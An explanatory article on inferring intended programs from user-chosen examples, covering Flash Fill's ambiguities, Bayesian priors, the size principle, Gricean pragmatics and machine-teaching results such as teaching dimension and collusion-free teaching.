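# Inferring the intended program from examples that a person chose

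## Why a few examples leave the program open

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a specification, a description of what the program should do. In programming by example, the specification is a short list of examples, each pairing an input with the output the user wants. A synthesizer takes the list and returns a program, which the user then runs on other inputs. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, distinguishes programming by example from programming by demonstration, where the user also supplies a trace of how each output was produced.

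The best-known synthesizer of this kind is Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel. Someone with a column of full names types the result they want beside the first entry, and Excel fills in the rest. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the language and search method behind Flash Fill, which is still on by default in Excel for Windows.

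A few examples almost never determine which program the user wants, because many programs reproduce all of them but give different outputs on the next input. However, people usually pick examples that they expect to convey the rule, so their choice of examples is also evidence about the rule.

### Three programs that fit one example

Suppose a user has a column of men's names and wants to convert each to a title and surname. The user gives one example, "Richard Feynman" → "Mr Feynman". This example comes from *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020). A program is consistent with a set of examples if it gives the stated output for every example. Here are three consistent programs and their outputs for two more names.

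| Program | Richard Feynman | Stephen Wolfram | Paul Dirac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule: "Mr", then the last word | Mr Feynman | Mr Wolfram | Mr Dirac |
| Over-general rule: "M", then the first letter of the input in lower case, then the last word | Mr Feynman | Ms Wolfram | Mp Dirac |
| Lookup-table program: "Mr Feynman" for every input | Mr Feynman | Mr Feynman | Mr Feynman |

The rule in the middle row is over-general because it lets part of the title vary with the input when the user meant the title to stay fixed. Pu and colleagues report that a synthesizer similar to Flash Fill made this mistake. It took the "r" of "Mr" from "Richard" and later produced "Ms Wolfram". The synthesizer's scoring penalised constant strings, and a program that copies the "r" from the input contains one fewer constant letter.

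A lookup-table program stores the answers to the given examples and returns something arbitrary for every other input. With a single example the table has one entry, and the program shown above returns that entry's answer for every input. A second example, "Stephen Wolfram" → "Mr Wolfram", would eliminate the over-general rule and this lookup-table program, but a table with two entries would fit both examples. Some lookup table fits any finite list of examples, so consistency with the examples can never eliminate memorisation on its own.

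The number of consistent programs is far larger than three. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes an Excel user who wanted "Mr." in front of each first name in a column and gave the example "Roger" → "Mr. Roger". The "M" has to be a constant, since "Roger" contains no "m". The "r" may be a constant or come from either end of "Roger". Flash Fill found more than a thousand expressions that extract the "r" from the input and more than ten thousand that extract "Roger", which makes more than ten million programs from one example. Many of them differ only on names further down the column. For example, "the first character" and "the fifth character from the end" pick out the same letter in "Roger" and in "Simon", but in "Benjamin" the first expression picks out "B" and the second picks out "j".

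In *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples*, Ellis and Gulwani (2017) put the number of programs consistent with the examples at around 10^100 in realistic cases. That figure is for small languages designed for editing text. Chan and Cotterell (2026) point out in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* that the number is infinite in a general-purpose language.

More examples would rule out more programs, but users dislike supplying them. According to Ellis and Gulwani, Microsoft refused to ship Flash Fill until it could learn common tasks from a single example.

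### Bayes' rule for programs

Bayes' rule gives the standard way to set out the problem:

P(program | examples) ∝ P(examples | program) × P(program)

The left-hand side is the probability that a particular program is the intended one, given the examples. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each candidate program by the total over all candidates gives probabilities that add up to one. P(program) is the prior, the probability the synthesizer assigns to a program before it receives any examples, which may be higher for shorter programs. P(examples | program) is the probability that the user would have supplied these examples if they wanted that program.

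Most systems reduce P(examples | program) to a yes-or-no check. In Chan and Cotterell's version, it is one if the program reproduces every example and zero otherwise. MIT CSAIL's *Lecture 21*, from Solar-Lezama's course, starts from a similar factor and combines it with a prior that falls as programs get longer.

The examples can therefore only rule programs out. When two programs are both consistent with the examples, each has its prior multiplied by one, so the ratio between their probabilities stays the same. If the prior made the over-general rule twice as probable as the intended rule before the user typed anything, it stays twice as probable for as long as both rules remain consistent with the examples.

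Most work on ambiguity therefore changes the second factor, the prior. Singh and Gulwani, for example, replaced a hand-written preference for simple programs with a ranking learned from data. With the learned ranking, Flash Fill needed an average of 1.48 examples instead of 4.17 on more than 175 spreadsheet tasks, and it learned 74% of the tasks from one example.

It is hard to find a general preference that never fails. A short piece of output, such as the "r" of "Mr." in "Mr. Roger", should be a constant. But another user in Singh and Gulwani's paper wanted "Mark Sipser" → "M.Sipser", where the equally short "M" has to come from the input. A preference for simplicity can also mislead. In Ellis and Gulwani's example "[CPT-00350" → "[CPT-00350]", the simplest program adds a closing bracket, so it adds a second one to a later entry in the column that already has one.

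The same paper describes an error similar to "Ms Wolfram". From the example "Rebecca" → "Dr. Rebecca", an existing Microsoft system learned a program that turned "Oliver" into "Do. Oliver". The error came from two reasonable preferences, one against constants and one for extracting the start of the input. A prior over program structure learned from data made the same error, so the researchers looked at how programs run. The faulty program extracts the "R" and then all of "Rebecca", so it reads the same letter twice, which intended programs seldom do. Penalizing overlapping extractions fixed this case, but that penalty alone would not fix the Feynman case, because "R" and "Feynman" come from separate parts of the input.

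More recent work uses language models to supply the preference. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, have a language model propose programs, then keep the one with the fewest errors on held-out examples. Chan and Cotterell use a language model as the prior and let the synthesizer choose further inputs for the user to label. Their method raised accuracy on CodeARC, a benchmark for inferring programs from examples, by up to 22 percentage points over an agent that relied on the language model alone, although the model's poorly calibrated probabilities limited the result.

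The other common approach is to ask the user. *ValiAssist* (2026) sorts earlier systems into those that rank the consistent programs and those that have the user resolve the ambiguity through previews and confirmations. In *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), the user answers a multiple-choice question that separates the remaining candidates, and does not need to label another example. These methods work, but each question takes the user some effort, and the answers only add evidence without extracting more from the examples already given.

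Pu and colleagues turned to the first factor, P(examples | program). To see what the yes-or-no check leaves out, it helps to split an example into its two parts:

P(input, output | program) = P(input | program) × P(output | input, program)

For a program without randomness, P(output | input, program) is the consistency check, which equals one if the program produces that output from the input and zero otherwise. P(input | program) is the probability that a user who had this program in mind would pick this input to show. If that probability is the same for every program, it cancels in normalization, so the usual method can ignore it without changing the result.

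In some settings, a synthesizer can correctly ignore P(input | program), the probability of an input given the intended program. When Chan and Cotterell's algorithm asks for a further example, the algorithm picks the input and the user only answers. Singhal and colleagues assume that the inputs come at random from a fixed distribution. In neither case does anyone choose an input to indicate the program. If the user does choose the input with the program in mind, P(input | program) differs between programs, and a synthesizer that ignores it loses evidence about which program the user intended.

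### What a cooperative speaker leaves unsaid

The idea that such a choice carries information comes from the philosophy of language. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that conversation is mostly a cooperative effort, in which people expect one another to contribute what the shared purpose requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle, and one of the more specific maxims under it is "Make your contribution as informative as is required". Because hearers assume the speaker is cooperative, they infer more than the words literally mean.

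The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives a stock example. Someone remarks that some athletes smoke, and the listener concludes that not all of them do. The sentence does not mean this, since it would be true even if every athlete smoked. The listener draws the conclusion because a cooperative speaker who knew that all athletes smoke could just as easily have said "all", and would have.

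The conclusion depends on what the listener believes about the speaker. If the question had been "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?", the reply "Some athletes smoke" would suggest that the speaker does not know. Speakers can also cancel the inference by adding "indeed, all do". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists objections to Grice's theory, including that speakers often have goals other than being informative. That objection applies equally to any synthesizer that treats its user as a cooperative speaker.

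Grice applied the principle to actions as well as talk. If he is mending a car and needs four screws, he expects a helper to hand him four, rather than two or six. Giving examples to a synthesizer is also a purposeful act, and Pu and colleagues model it as communication, with the user as speaker, the synthesizer as listener and the examples as what the speaker says.

"Richard Feynman" would be a poor example for a user who wanted the strange, over-general rule, "M" followed by the person's initial, because "Mr" looks like an ordinary title. "Paul Dirac" → "Mp Dirac" would make the rule obvious. The user's choice of Feynman is therefore some evidence against the over-general rule, even though that rule is consistent with the example.

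How much a user's choice of examples reveals about the intended program depends on whether the user chose them at all. In the three spreadsheet cases that open Singh and Gulwani's paper, the example is the top row of the column. A user who fills in whichever row comes first reveals little by the choice. The choice is strongest as evidence when people are free to make up their own examples or select them from many.

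### A game with four cells

Real program spaces are too large to reason about by hand, so Pu and colleagues introduce the idea with a small game. It uses a row of four cells, numbered here from 1 to 4. The speaker thinks of an unbroken segment of the row, and the listener must identify it. There are ten segments: four of one cell, three of two cells, two of three cells, and the whole row. Each segment represents a program that takes a cell number and returns "filled" or "empty". An example gives the state of one cell, such as "cell 2: filled". With four cells and two possible states, there are eight possible examples.

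Suppose that the speaker gives two examples, marking cells 2 and 3 as filled. Four segments are consistent with them.

| Segment | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells 2 to 3 | empty | filled | filled | empty |
| Cells 1 to 3 | filled | filled | filled | empty |
| Cells 2 to 4 | empty | filled | filled | filled |
| Cells 1 to 4 | filled | filled | filled | filled |

A synthesizer that checks only for consistency and has no prior preference among segments gives each of these a probability of one quarter. Pu and colleagues expect a person to settle on cells 2 to 3, as most readers probably already have, because they take the marks to show the two ends of the segment. A speaker who meant the whole row could have marked cells 1 and 4, which fit no other segment. A synthesizer can imitate this reasoning by calculating, for each segment, how likely a helpful speaker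 would be to make these two marks.

Unlike a program, a segment in this game has no source code, so a prior cannot use program length or structure. The rules also exclude most memorising programs. For example, none of the ten segments fills cells 1 and 4 and leaves the middle empty, whereas a general-purpose language can express any such table. The guess "cells 2 to 3" does not by itself prove that people reason about the speaker, because a preference for short segments would produce the same guess.

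## Random examples: what can be inferred when nobody is teaching

The marks in the four-cell game are informative because a helpful speaker chose them. Examples can also favour one consistent rule over another when nobody is trying to help, as long as the way they arise depends on the rule. Research on how people generalise distinguishes two ways in which examples might arise. The simplest rules answer yes or no, such as whether a mushroom is edible, and a rule "covers" the cases where the answer is yes.

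Under weak sampling, inputs arrive independently of the rule, and someone labels them. For example, a walker picks whatever mushrooms grow along the path, and an expert sorts them into edible and inedible. Under strong sampling, the examples come from the cases that the rule covers, as when the expert hands the walker a few mushrooms at random from a basket of edible ones.

Strong sampling makes narrow rules more probable. If a rule covers a certain number of cases (its size) and each is equally likely to come up, then any one of them has a probability of 1/size. For n independent draws, these probabilities multiply:

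P(examples | rule) = (1/size)^n

A rule that doesn't cover every example has probability zero. If two rules both cover all the examples, but one covers half as many possible examples as the other, each example doubles the support for the smaller rule relative to the larger one. This is called the size principle, and after ten examples it favors the smaller rule by a factor of 1,024.

Under weak sampling, the walker is equally likely to come across a given mushroom whichever rule is true. All rules that fit the examples then have the same likelihood, so the calculation reduces to checking whether each rule fits, as most synthesizers do.

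### The number game

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* studies the size principle with a guessing game about small programs. Each program takes a whole number up to 100 and returns "yes" or "no" according to a simple concept, such as "odd" or "between 30 and 45". The learner sees a few numbers drawn at random from those that get a "yes" and judges which other numbers would also get a "yes".

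Suppose the examples are 2, 8, 16 and 64. Most people think of powers of two, although many other rules fit. The range contains seven powers of two, counting 1, and 50 even numbers, so a single example, 16, favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/7, or about 7 to 1. Four examples favour it by (50/7)^4, or about 2,600 to 1. The table gives the same comparison for two other rules, leaving out any prior preference.

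| Alternative rule | Numbers covered | Odds after 16 | Odds after 2, 8, 16, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 7 to 1 for powers of two | 2,600 to 1 for powers of two |
| Numbers under 80 | 79 | 11 to 1 for powers of two | 16,000 to 1 for powers of two |
| Powers of two except 4 and 32 | 5 | 1.4 to 1 against powers of two | 3.8 to 1 against powers of two |

The bottom row shows a weakness of the size principle. It favours the narrowest rule that fits the examples, however odd, and the narrowest is a bare list of the examples themselves. The rule "2, 8, 16 or 64 and nothing else" beats "powers of two" by about 9 to 1. The prior has to count against such lists. Tenenbaum's model excludes them and includes only 5,083 rules, which are either familiar mathematical properties or unbroken ranges of numbers.

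Tenenbaum compared the model with the judgments of eight people, who rated how likely each of 30 test numbers was to belong to the concept. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 slightly higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two near one and everything else near zero. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple mathematical rule, the ratings fell gradually on either side of the examples. The size principle explains this difference too. The range 16 to 23 is slightly smaller than the range 15 to 24, so four examples favour it by only 2.4 to 1, and many similar ranges remain plausible.

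The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. A version that checked only for consistency accounted for 74%. It did well with single examples but did not become more selective with four. A third version kept the size principle but used only the smallest consistent rule, and it accounted for 47%. The size principle seems to describe people's judgments only if they also keep less likely rules in mind. However, the sample was small, with eight participants, and they were told that the examples were random draws from the concept.

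### Do people notice how the examples arose?

A better test keeps the examples the same and changes where they come from. Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum did this in 2007 with adults and children who were learning a made-up word for a kind of object. Everyone saw three objects that the word applied to, all from the same narrow category. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word's meaning picked all three. In the other, as the textbook chapter *Sampling assumptions* explains, the teacher picked only one, and the learner, who probably did not know the meaning, picked the other two. Participants then judged whether the word also applied to objects in a wider category.

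Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, later repeated the experiment with displays in which each wider category held 15 objects and each narrow one held five. If a teacher draws three objects at random from those the word covers, and all three are in the narrow category, the size principle predicts that the odds of the narrow meaning over the wider one are multiplied by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. If the teacher draws only one and the learner guesses the other two, the odds are multiplied by only 3.

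Xu and Tenenbaum found that, as predicted, people who had learned from the teacher kept more closely to the narrow meaning. The gap was large, at 1.49 standard deviations among 14 adults and 1.21 among 24 children. With so few participants these estimates are very imprecise, and the 95% interval for adults runs from 0.01 to 2.97. Lewis and Frank also point out that the adult result is statistically significant under the test in the original report but not under the one they used (p = 0.11).

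Lewis and Frank ran five replications, four online and one in person. In the first, with 195 people after exclusions, the gap was only 0.17 standard deviations and not statistically distinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that the online teacher was just a line of text, so participants may not have thought of anyone as choosing the objects. Together, the five replications showed that people were sensitive to who chose the examples, but the effect was much smaller than in the original study.

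Even a solid result here would leave some doubt about the size principle, because the experiment does not separate strong sampling from teaching. A teacher who knows the word might pick helpful objects instead of random ones, and a participant who expects this has a further reason to prefer the narrow meaning.

The size principle also predicts that people who see three Dalmatians, all called "fep", will think the word means Dalmatian and not dog. Spencer, Perone and colleagues found this narrowing when people saw the objects all at once, but not when the objects appeared one after another, even with six of them. The formula multiplies the same numbers in either case, so timing should make no difference. Spencer and colleagues attribute the effect to attention, memory and visual comparison.

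People also differ in how much they infer from an example. *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (Navarro, Dry and Lee, 2012) illustrates why someone might be cautious, with the example of a person learning how strong beer is. The person's first four beers are two Victoria Bitters, a Tooheys New and a Coopers Pale Ale, all at about 4.5% alcohol. A learner who treated these as independent draws from all the world's beers would have strong evidence that beer is always between 4% and 5%. But two of them are the same brand and all four are Australian, so a careful learner would not be surprised to find a Belgian beer at 8.5%.

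To allow for this, Navarro and colleagues give each example a probability θ of being a strong sample and 1 − θ of being a weak one:

P(example | rule) = (1 − θ) × 1/(number of possible cases) + θ × 1/size

Setting θ to one gives the size principle, and setting it to zero gives the consistency check. At intermediate values, the learner still favours the narrower rule, but its preference grows more slowly with each example. In the number game, a learner with θ = 0.1 would favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 2 to 1 after one example and 20 to 1 after four. Under pure strong sampling, the ratio after four examples would be 2,600 to 1.

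In two experiments on judgments along a single scale, Navarro and colleagues estimated θ for each participant. Most people's answers fitted some mixture of strong and weak sampling, but the proportions varied widely between people and also shifted with the pattern of the examples. A synthesizer that assumed one fixed θ for all users would therefore infer too much from some people's examples and too little from others'.

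### Short rules that fit everything

The usual prior in program synthesis favours short programs, which can lead to a useless answer when all the examples are positive. Regular expressions, which are patterns that match sets of strings, show the problem clearly. In *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023) built a synthesizer for a small family of patterns over the digits 0 and 1 and tested it with users. One pattern, 0\*1+0\*, matches strings with a single unbroken run of ones, such as 1100, 0010 and 0111. Another, [01]\*, matches every string of zeros and ones.

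The pattern [01]\* is shorter than 0\*1+0\* and matches every string that 0\*1+0\* matches. A user who wants the narrower pattern could supply positive examples forever without ruling out the broader one. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) gives a more familiar case. Someone asks for a pattern that matches 123-7890 and gets one that matches all strings, which is technically correct but unhelpful.

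Strong sampling can distinguish 0\*1+0\* from [01]\*. Of the 16 four-digit binary strings, [01]\* matches all 16 and 0\*1+0\* matches ten. If the examples are random draws from the four-digit strings that the intended pattern matches, each one favours 0\*1+0\* by 1.6 to 1. Even if the prior favoured [01]\* by 10 to 1 because it is shorter, five examples would be enough to outweigh it.

Muggleton's *Learning from Positive Data* (1996) turned this balance between shortness and narrowness into a general method. It started from a result that E. M. Gold published in 1967. Any finite list of positive strings is consistent with at least two hypotheses, a short and far too general one that accepts every string and a long one that accepts only the strings on the list. Gold showed that, because of this, no method can be sure of eventually settling on the right regular language (a set of strings that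 a regular expression can describe) from positive examples alone.

Muggleton gave up the demand for certainty and looked for the most probable hypothesis. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule, the best hypothesis after m positive examples is the consistent one with the lowest score:

score = size of the program + m × ln(generality)

Here "size" refers to the program's description, not the number of cases it covers. It is minus the logarithm of the prior, so longer programs have larger sizes if the prior favours short ones. Generality is the probability that a randomly chosen case satisfies the hypothesis. The logarithm of a number below one is negative, so narrow hypotheses get lower, and therefore better, scores, and this advantage grows with every example. Using a probability instead of a count lets the method handle rules that cover infinitely many cases, such as "the second list is the reverse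 of the first".

The score also penalises memorisation. A list of the examples has very low generality, but its description gets longer with each new string, while the description of 0\*1+0\* stays the same length. In Muggleton's tests on animal classification, illegal chess positions and a simple grammar, learning from positive examples alone was about as accurate as learning from a mixture of positive and negative ones. However, *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) notes that the method assumes error-free data and measures program size only coarsely.

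### Learning from one positive example

In *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example*, Muggleton (2023) later applied the same score to a single example. He opens with an analogy from an intelligence test: "alice" is to "ECILA" as "bert" is to what? Most people answer "TREB", because the second word is the first one reversed and put in capitals. With m = 1, the score is the size of the program plus the logarithm of its generality. The hypothesis "any word goes with any other word" is very short, but its generality is one, so the second term is zero and does not lower its score. "Reversed and in capitals" is longer but holds for only a tiny fraction of word pairs, which lowers its score.

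Muggleton also shows that the expected error after one example is at most 4.66 times the generality of the true rule, which is the share of cases the rule covers. If the true rule covers 1% of cases, the expected error is at most about 5%. His 1996 limit after one example was 233%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%.

This result is weaker than it sounds. Muggleton measures error as the probability that the learned rule and the true rule disagree about a randomly chosen case. If the true rule covers only 1% of cases, a rule that accepts the one example and rejects everything else disagrees with it less than 1% of the time. Memorising the example therefore does better than the limit requires. One of Muggleton's test programs, learned from the string "abcdefcdefgh", has a calculated accuracy above 99.57%. That program accepts about one case in 1,100. If the true rule is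 equally narrow, a program that accepted only the original string would be more than 99.9% accurate. The limit on the error therefore does not show that the program will give the right answer for "bert".

### Why the size principle does not help with functions

Most programs people want from a synthesizer return an output for each input, like one that turns "Richard Feynman" into "Mr Feynman". Muggleton points out that his result still applies to such a function, because it can be treated as a relation between inputs and outputs. But the generality term then does little to distinguish one function from another.

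Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs and 1,000 possible outputs, which makes a million equally likely pairs. A deterministic function that returns an answer for every input covers exactly 1,000 of these pairs, even if it always returns "ECILA". All such functions are therefore equally general, so only the prior distinguishes between the ones that fit the examples.

Likewise, if the user picks a name at random from a column of 1,000, the probability of picking "Richard Feynman" is 1/1,000 whichever program the user wants, so the Feynman example has the same likelihood under all three programs that fit it.

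The number game avoids this problem because it shows only numbers that fit the rule. If someone drew numbers at random from 1 to 100 and showed each with its label, the probability of seeing "16: yes" would be 1/100 under both "powers of two" and "even numbers". The extra information comes entirely from showing only positive cases, which requires knowing the rule's answers.

Programs that fail on some inputs are a worrying exception. Suppose a synthesizer assumes the examples are random draws from the inputs the intended program can handle. A lookup table that holds three names and gives an error for any other can handle three inputs, while a general program can handle all 1,000 inputs. After three examples, the size principle would favour the table by (1,000/3)^3, or about 37 million to 1.

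When a function always returns an answer, the choice of inputs is informative only if the person choosing knows the function and lets that knowledge affect the choice. For example, someone might choose the example "Paul Dirac" to reveal the over-general rule.

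## Teaching sets: the fewest examples that identify a program

Someone who knows the intended program can choose examples that rule out the alternatives, and usually needs fewer than if the examples were drawn at random. Researchers in machine teaching study how few are enough. Their basic concept is the teaching set, a set of examples consistent with only one program in the space under consideration. A teaching set works for any learner that returns a program consistent with the examples, whatever its prior, because there is only one such program.

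Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, used teaching sets to measure how hard a whole space of programs is to teach. Each program has a smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of the space is the size of the largest of these:

teaching dimension = max over programs of (size of the program's smallest teaching set)

This is the number of examples that a perfect teacher needs for the hardest program in the space.

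In the four-cell game, the program is an unbroken segment of a row, and each example gives the state of one cell. Two examples identify the whole row: cells 1 and 4 are filled, and no other segment includes both. The segment "cells 2 to 3" takes all four examples. Without the example for cell 1, "cells 1 to 3" would also fit, and without the one for cell 4, "cells 2 to 4" would. Without the example for cell 2, the segment could be cell 3 alone, and without the one for cell 3, it could be cell 2 alone. The teaching dimension is therefore 4. Most readers guess "cells 2 to 3" from two examples, but a learner that only checks for consistency needs four.

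A single program can make the teaching dimension of a whole space high. Goldman and Kearns describe a space with one program that answers "yes" to every input and, for each input, another program that answers "yes" to everything except that input. Each program with an exception can be identified by one example, the input it answers "no" to. The program without exceptions needs an example for every input, because each example rules out only one other program. Removing that program lowers the teaching dimension of the space to 1.

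In a general-purpose language, infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, so strict teaching sets exist only in restricted languages. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) uses the teaching dimension to bound the number of examples needed to synthesize a program from a finite space, without assuming anything about how the synthesizer generalises. Finding the smallest teaching set can be hard even in a finite space. Goldman and Kearns show that it is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem, which is to pick the fewest sets that together include every item. Here the items are the rival programs, and each example covers the programs it rules out.

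### A learner that expects a good teacher

*Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) argues that the teaching dimension does not fully capture cooperation between teacher and learner. One of its cases amounts to a row of n cells in which at most one is filled. The teacher can identify a row with a filled cell by showing that cell, but needs n examples to identify the empty row, because any cell not shown might be filled. But a learner who trusts the teacher can conclude that the row is empty after seeing one empty cell, since the teacher would have shown a filled cell if there were one.

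Recursive teaching turns this reasoning into a procedure:

1. Find the programs with the smallest teaching sets and set them aside.
2. Work out new teaching sets for the remaining programs, which now only have to be told apart from one another.
3. Repeat until no programs are left.

The learner can run the same procedure, and it picks the consistent program that was set aside last. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set the procedure uses.

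In the four-cell game, the first round sets aside the whole row, cell 1 alone and cell 4 alone, each of which needs two examples. "Cells 1 to 3" previously needed three examples, but with the whole row gone, "cell 1: filled" and "cell 3: filled" are enough. The second round sets aside six segments, which also need two examples each. Only "cells 2 to 3" is left, so it needs no examples. The recursive teaching dimension is 2, and no method could do better, because there are ten segments and a teacher limited to one example has only nine options, which are the eight possible examples and giving none.

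If the learner sees that cells 2 and 3 are filled, it now picks "cells 2 to 3", as a person would. But it would also have picked that segment before seeing any examples, which people wouldn't expect in a conversation.

*Preference-based Teaching* (2017) explains that recursive teaching is a special case of preference-based teaching. The teacher and learner share an order of preference among programs, and the learner returns the most preferred program that fits the examples. The teacher only needs to rule out the programs the learner would prefer to the intended one. If they both prefer shorter segments, the teacher can mark just the two ends. The table compares the three approaches and omits four segments that are mirror images of the ones shown.

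| Intended segment | Any consistent learner | Recursive teaching | Shared preference for shorter segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1 filled, 2 empty | 1 filled, 2 empty | 1 filled |
| Cell 2 | 1 empty, 2 filled, 3 empty | 1 empty, 3 empty | 2 filled |
| Cells 1 to 2 | 1 filled, 2 filled, 3 empty | 1 filled, 3 empty | 1 filled, 2 filled |
| Cells 1 to 3 | 1 filled, 3 filled, 4 empty | 1 filled, 3 filled | 1 filled, 3 filled |
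| Cells 2 to 3 | all four cells | no examples | 2 filled, 3 filled |
| Cells 1 to 4 | 1 filled, 4 filled | 1 filled, 4 filled | 1 filled, 4 filled |
| Average number of examples, all ten segments | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The savings can be much larger in bigger spaces. Zilles and colleagues consider patterns that fix some bits of a binary string and leave the others free. If a teacher shows that 0100 and 0111 both match, most people would guess that a match must start with 01, because a helpful teacher would have varied the first two bits if they didn't matter. A learner that only checks for consistency needs four examples to identify this pattern, two strings that match and, for each fixed bit, one that doesn't. The teaching dimension for strings of m bits is 2^m, since the space includes a pattern that matches nothing, and the teacher has to show every string to identify it. With recursive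 teaching, two examples are enough for any pattern on strings of any length.

Some spaces need the more general, preference-based method. For example, the amounts of postage that one can make from 4-cent and 7-cent stamps form a set built from two values. *Preference-based Teaching* shows that a teacher can convey any set built this way from at most k values with k positive examples, whereas no fixed number of positive examples is enough for recursive teaching. For the stamps, the examples could be 4 and 7, if the learner prefers the smallest set that contains them.

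### Private codes

These methods all let the teacher rely on what the learner will assume, which makes cheating possible. Suppose a user and a synthesizer agree in advance on numbered lists of all programs and all inputs. To convey program 57, the user gives input 57 with its correct output. One correct example is then always enough, but someone without the lists may learn nothing about the program from it. Researchers call this collusion, or a coding trick. Goldman and Kearns excluded it by requiring the examples to work for every consistent learner, but this requirement also excludes the useful inferences in the table.

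In *Teaching a Smarter Learner*, Goldman and Mathias (1993) proposed a model that lets the teacher and learner be designed for each other. To rule out collusion, researchers take from their work the condition that the teacher's examples must be true of the intended program, and that the learner must still give the same answer if anyone adds more true examples.

The numbered lists usually fail this test. Suppose programs 12 and 57 give the same outputs for inputs 12 and 57. Adding input 12 to the example for program 57 gives the same two examples as adding input 57 to the example for program 12, but the condition requires the learner to answer "57" in the first case and "12" in the second.

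A learner with a fixed order of preference always meets the condition. If the intended program is the most preferred one that fits, adding true examples can only eliminate other programs. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) identifies the method that meets the condition with the fewest examples for the program that needs the most. This method, no-clash teaching, only has to avoid pairs like programs 12 and 57, where each fits the examples chosen for the other.

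Inference from the teacher's choice can fail the test even when it is reasonable, because an extra example that is true of the listener's guess can still change it. Suppose a speaker in the four-cell game marks cells 1 and 2 as filled, and the listener guesses "cells 1 to 2". The speaker then adds that cell 4 is empty. This fits the guess, but a speaker who meant "cells 1 to 2" could have ruled out every other segment by saying that cell 3 is empty. The listener might therefore reasonably switch to "cells 1 to 3", the only other segment that fits the examples.

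Zilles and colleagues formalize this reasoning as subset teaching. The teacher gives only part of a program's smallest teaching set, a part that belongs to no other program's smallest teaching set. In the four-cell game, "cell 1: filled, cell 2: filled" is such a part for "cells 1 to 2", and "cell 1: filled, cell 4: empty" is one for "cells 1 to 3". The three examples together contain both parts, so the learner cannot satisfy the condition for both segments.

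Subset teaching is also strange in that removing programs can make the others harder to teach. Take a row of five cells with one or two filled. Conveying that only cell 1 is filled takes four examples, but it takes two if the space also includes the empty row. With the empty row included, every smallest teaching set for "only cell 1" has to contain the example "cell 1 filled", so a pair such as "cell 1 filled, cell 2 empty" is recognisable as part of it. Zilles and colleagues think this makes sense because a cooperative teacher contrasts the intended program with its closest neighbours, which is only possible if those neighbours are in the space.

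They also consider Goldman and Mathias's condition too strict, since it rules out a learner who assumes that every example was chosen for a reason. *Matching based Parameters* (2026) mentions other recent papers arguing that the condition is unnatural in some applications. *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion*, however, treats it as weak protection against collusion and also considers a stricter condition. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2020) notes that collusion is less well understood when examples come one at a time, which is how many people give examples to a synthesizer.

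As an alternative, Zilles and colleagues propose a test: if someone reorders the programs or the inputs, or swaps "yes" and "no" for a particular input, the teacher's examples and the learner's answers should stay the same apart from that relabelling. Recursive and subset teaching both pass this test, but the numbered lists fail because their code depends on the order.

Neither test quite suits program synthesis. Goldman and Mathias's condition permits any shared order of preference, including one that the teacher and learner invented to put their favourite programs first. The relabelling test, taken literally, would reject a shared preference for short programs, because a program's length depends on the language's notation. A more practical test is whether the user and the synthesizer could each have arrived at the convention without agreeing on it beforehand. Two strangers can both work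 out that cell 3 would have been more informative than cell 4, and both may expect short programs to be more likely, but they would not come up with the same numbered lists.

### Teaching a whole programming language

In a general-purpose language, a finite set of examples can identify a program only if the teacher and learner share a preference among programs. *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes* (Hernández-Orallo and Telle, 2018) studied infinite spaces, including Turing machines, in which the learner uses a bias to choose between programs and the teacher uses the same bias to choose examples. *The teaching size* (Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2019) then tested the idea on a small language that can express any computation.

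They also measured the size of the examples instead of their number. A single example can identify a program if the example is long enough, so a program with a low teaching dimension may still need an enormous input or output. Their measure, the teaching size, is the number of bits in the smallest set of examples from which the learner finds the program.

The language, P3, has seven instructions, and its programs edit strings of zeros and ones. The learner tries programs from shortest to longest, breaking ties alphabetically, and returns the first one that gives the right outputs within a time limit. The teacher goes through sets of examples in order of size, runs the learner on each and records every new program the learner returns. Because the learner has a fixed order of preference, Goldman and Mathias's condition holds for all programs that finish within the time limit.

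One of the programs moves the first symbol of a string to the end. The teacher can convey it with two examples, 0100 → 1000 and 10010 → 00101, but no single example is enough. Two shorter programs drop the first symbol and add a fixed symbol to the end, one always a 0 and the other always a 1, so any single example fits one of them. Flash Fill has the same ambiguity between a constant and a copied character. The teacher's two examples resolve it because one string starts with 0 and the other with 1.

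The teacher tried 17,252 usable example sets of up to seven symbols in total and found 5,062 different programs. Of these, 663 needed one example, 2,563 needed two, 1,689 needed three and 147 needed four. When Telle and colleagues allowed only one example, of up to nine symbols, the teacher found 3,227 programs. These were generally longer, and many just stored the required output. Using as few examples as possible therefore encouraged memorisation, whereas keeping the total size small usually produced more general programs. One program needed nine symbols when taught with a single example, but only four in total with two examples.

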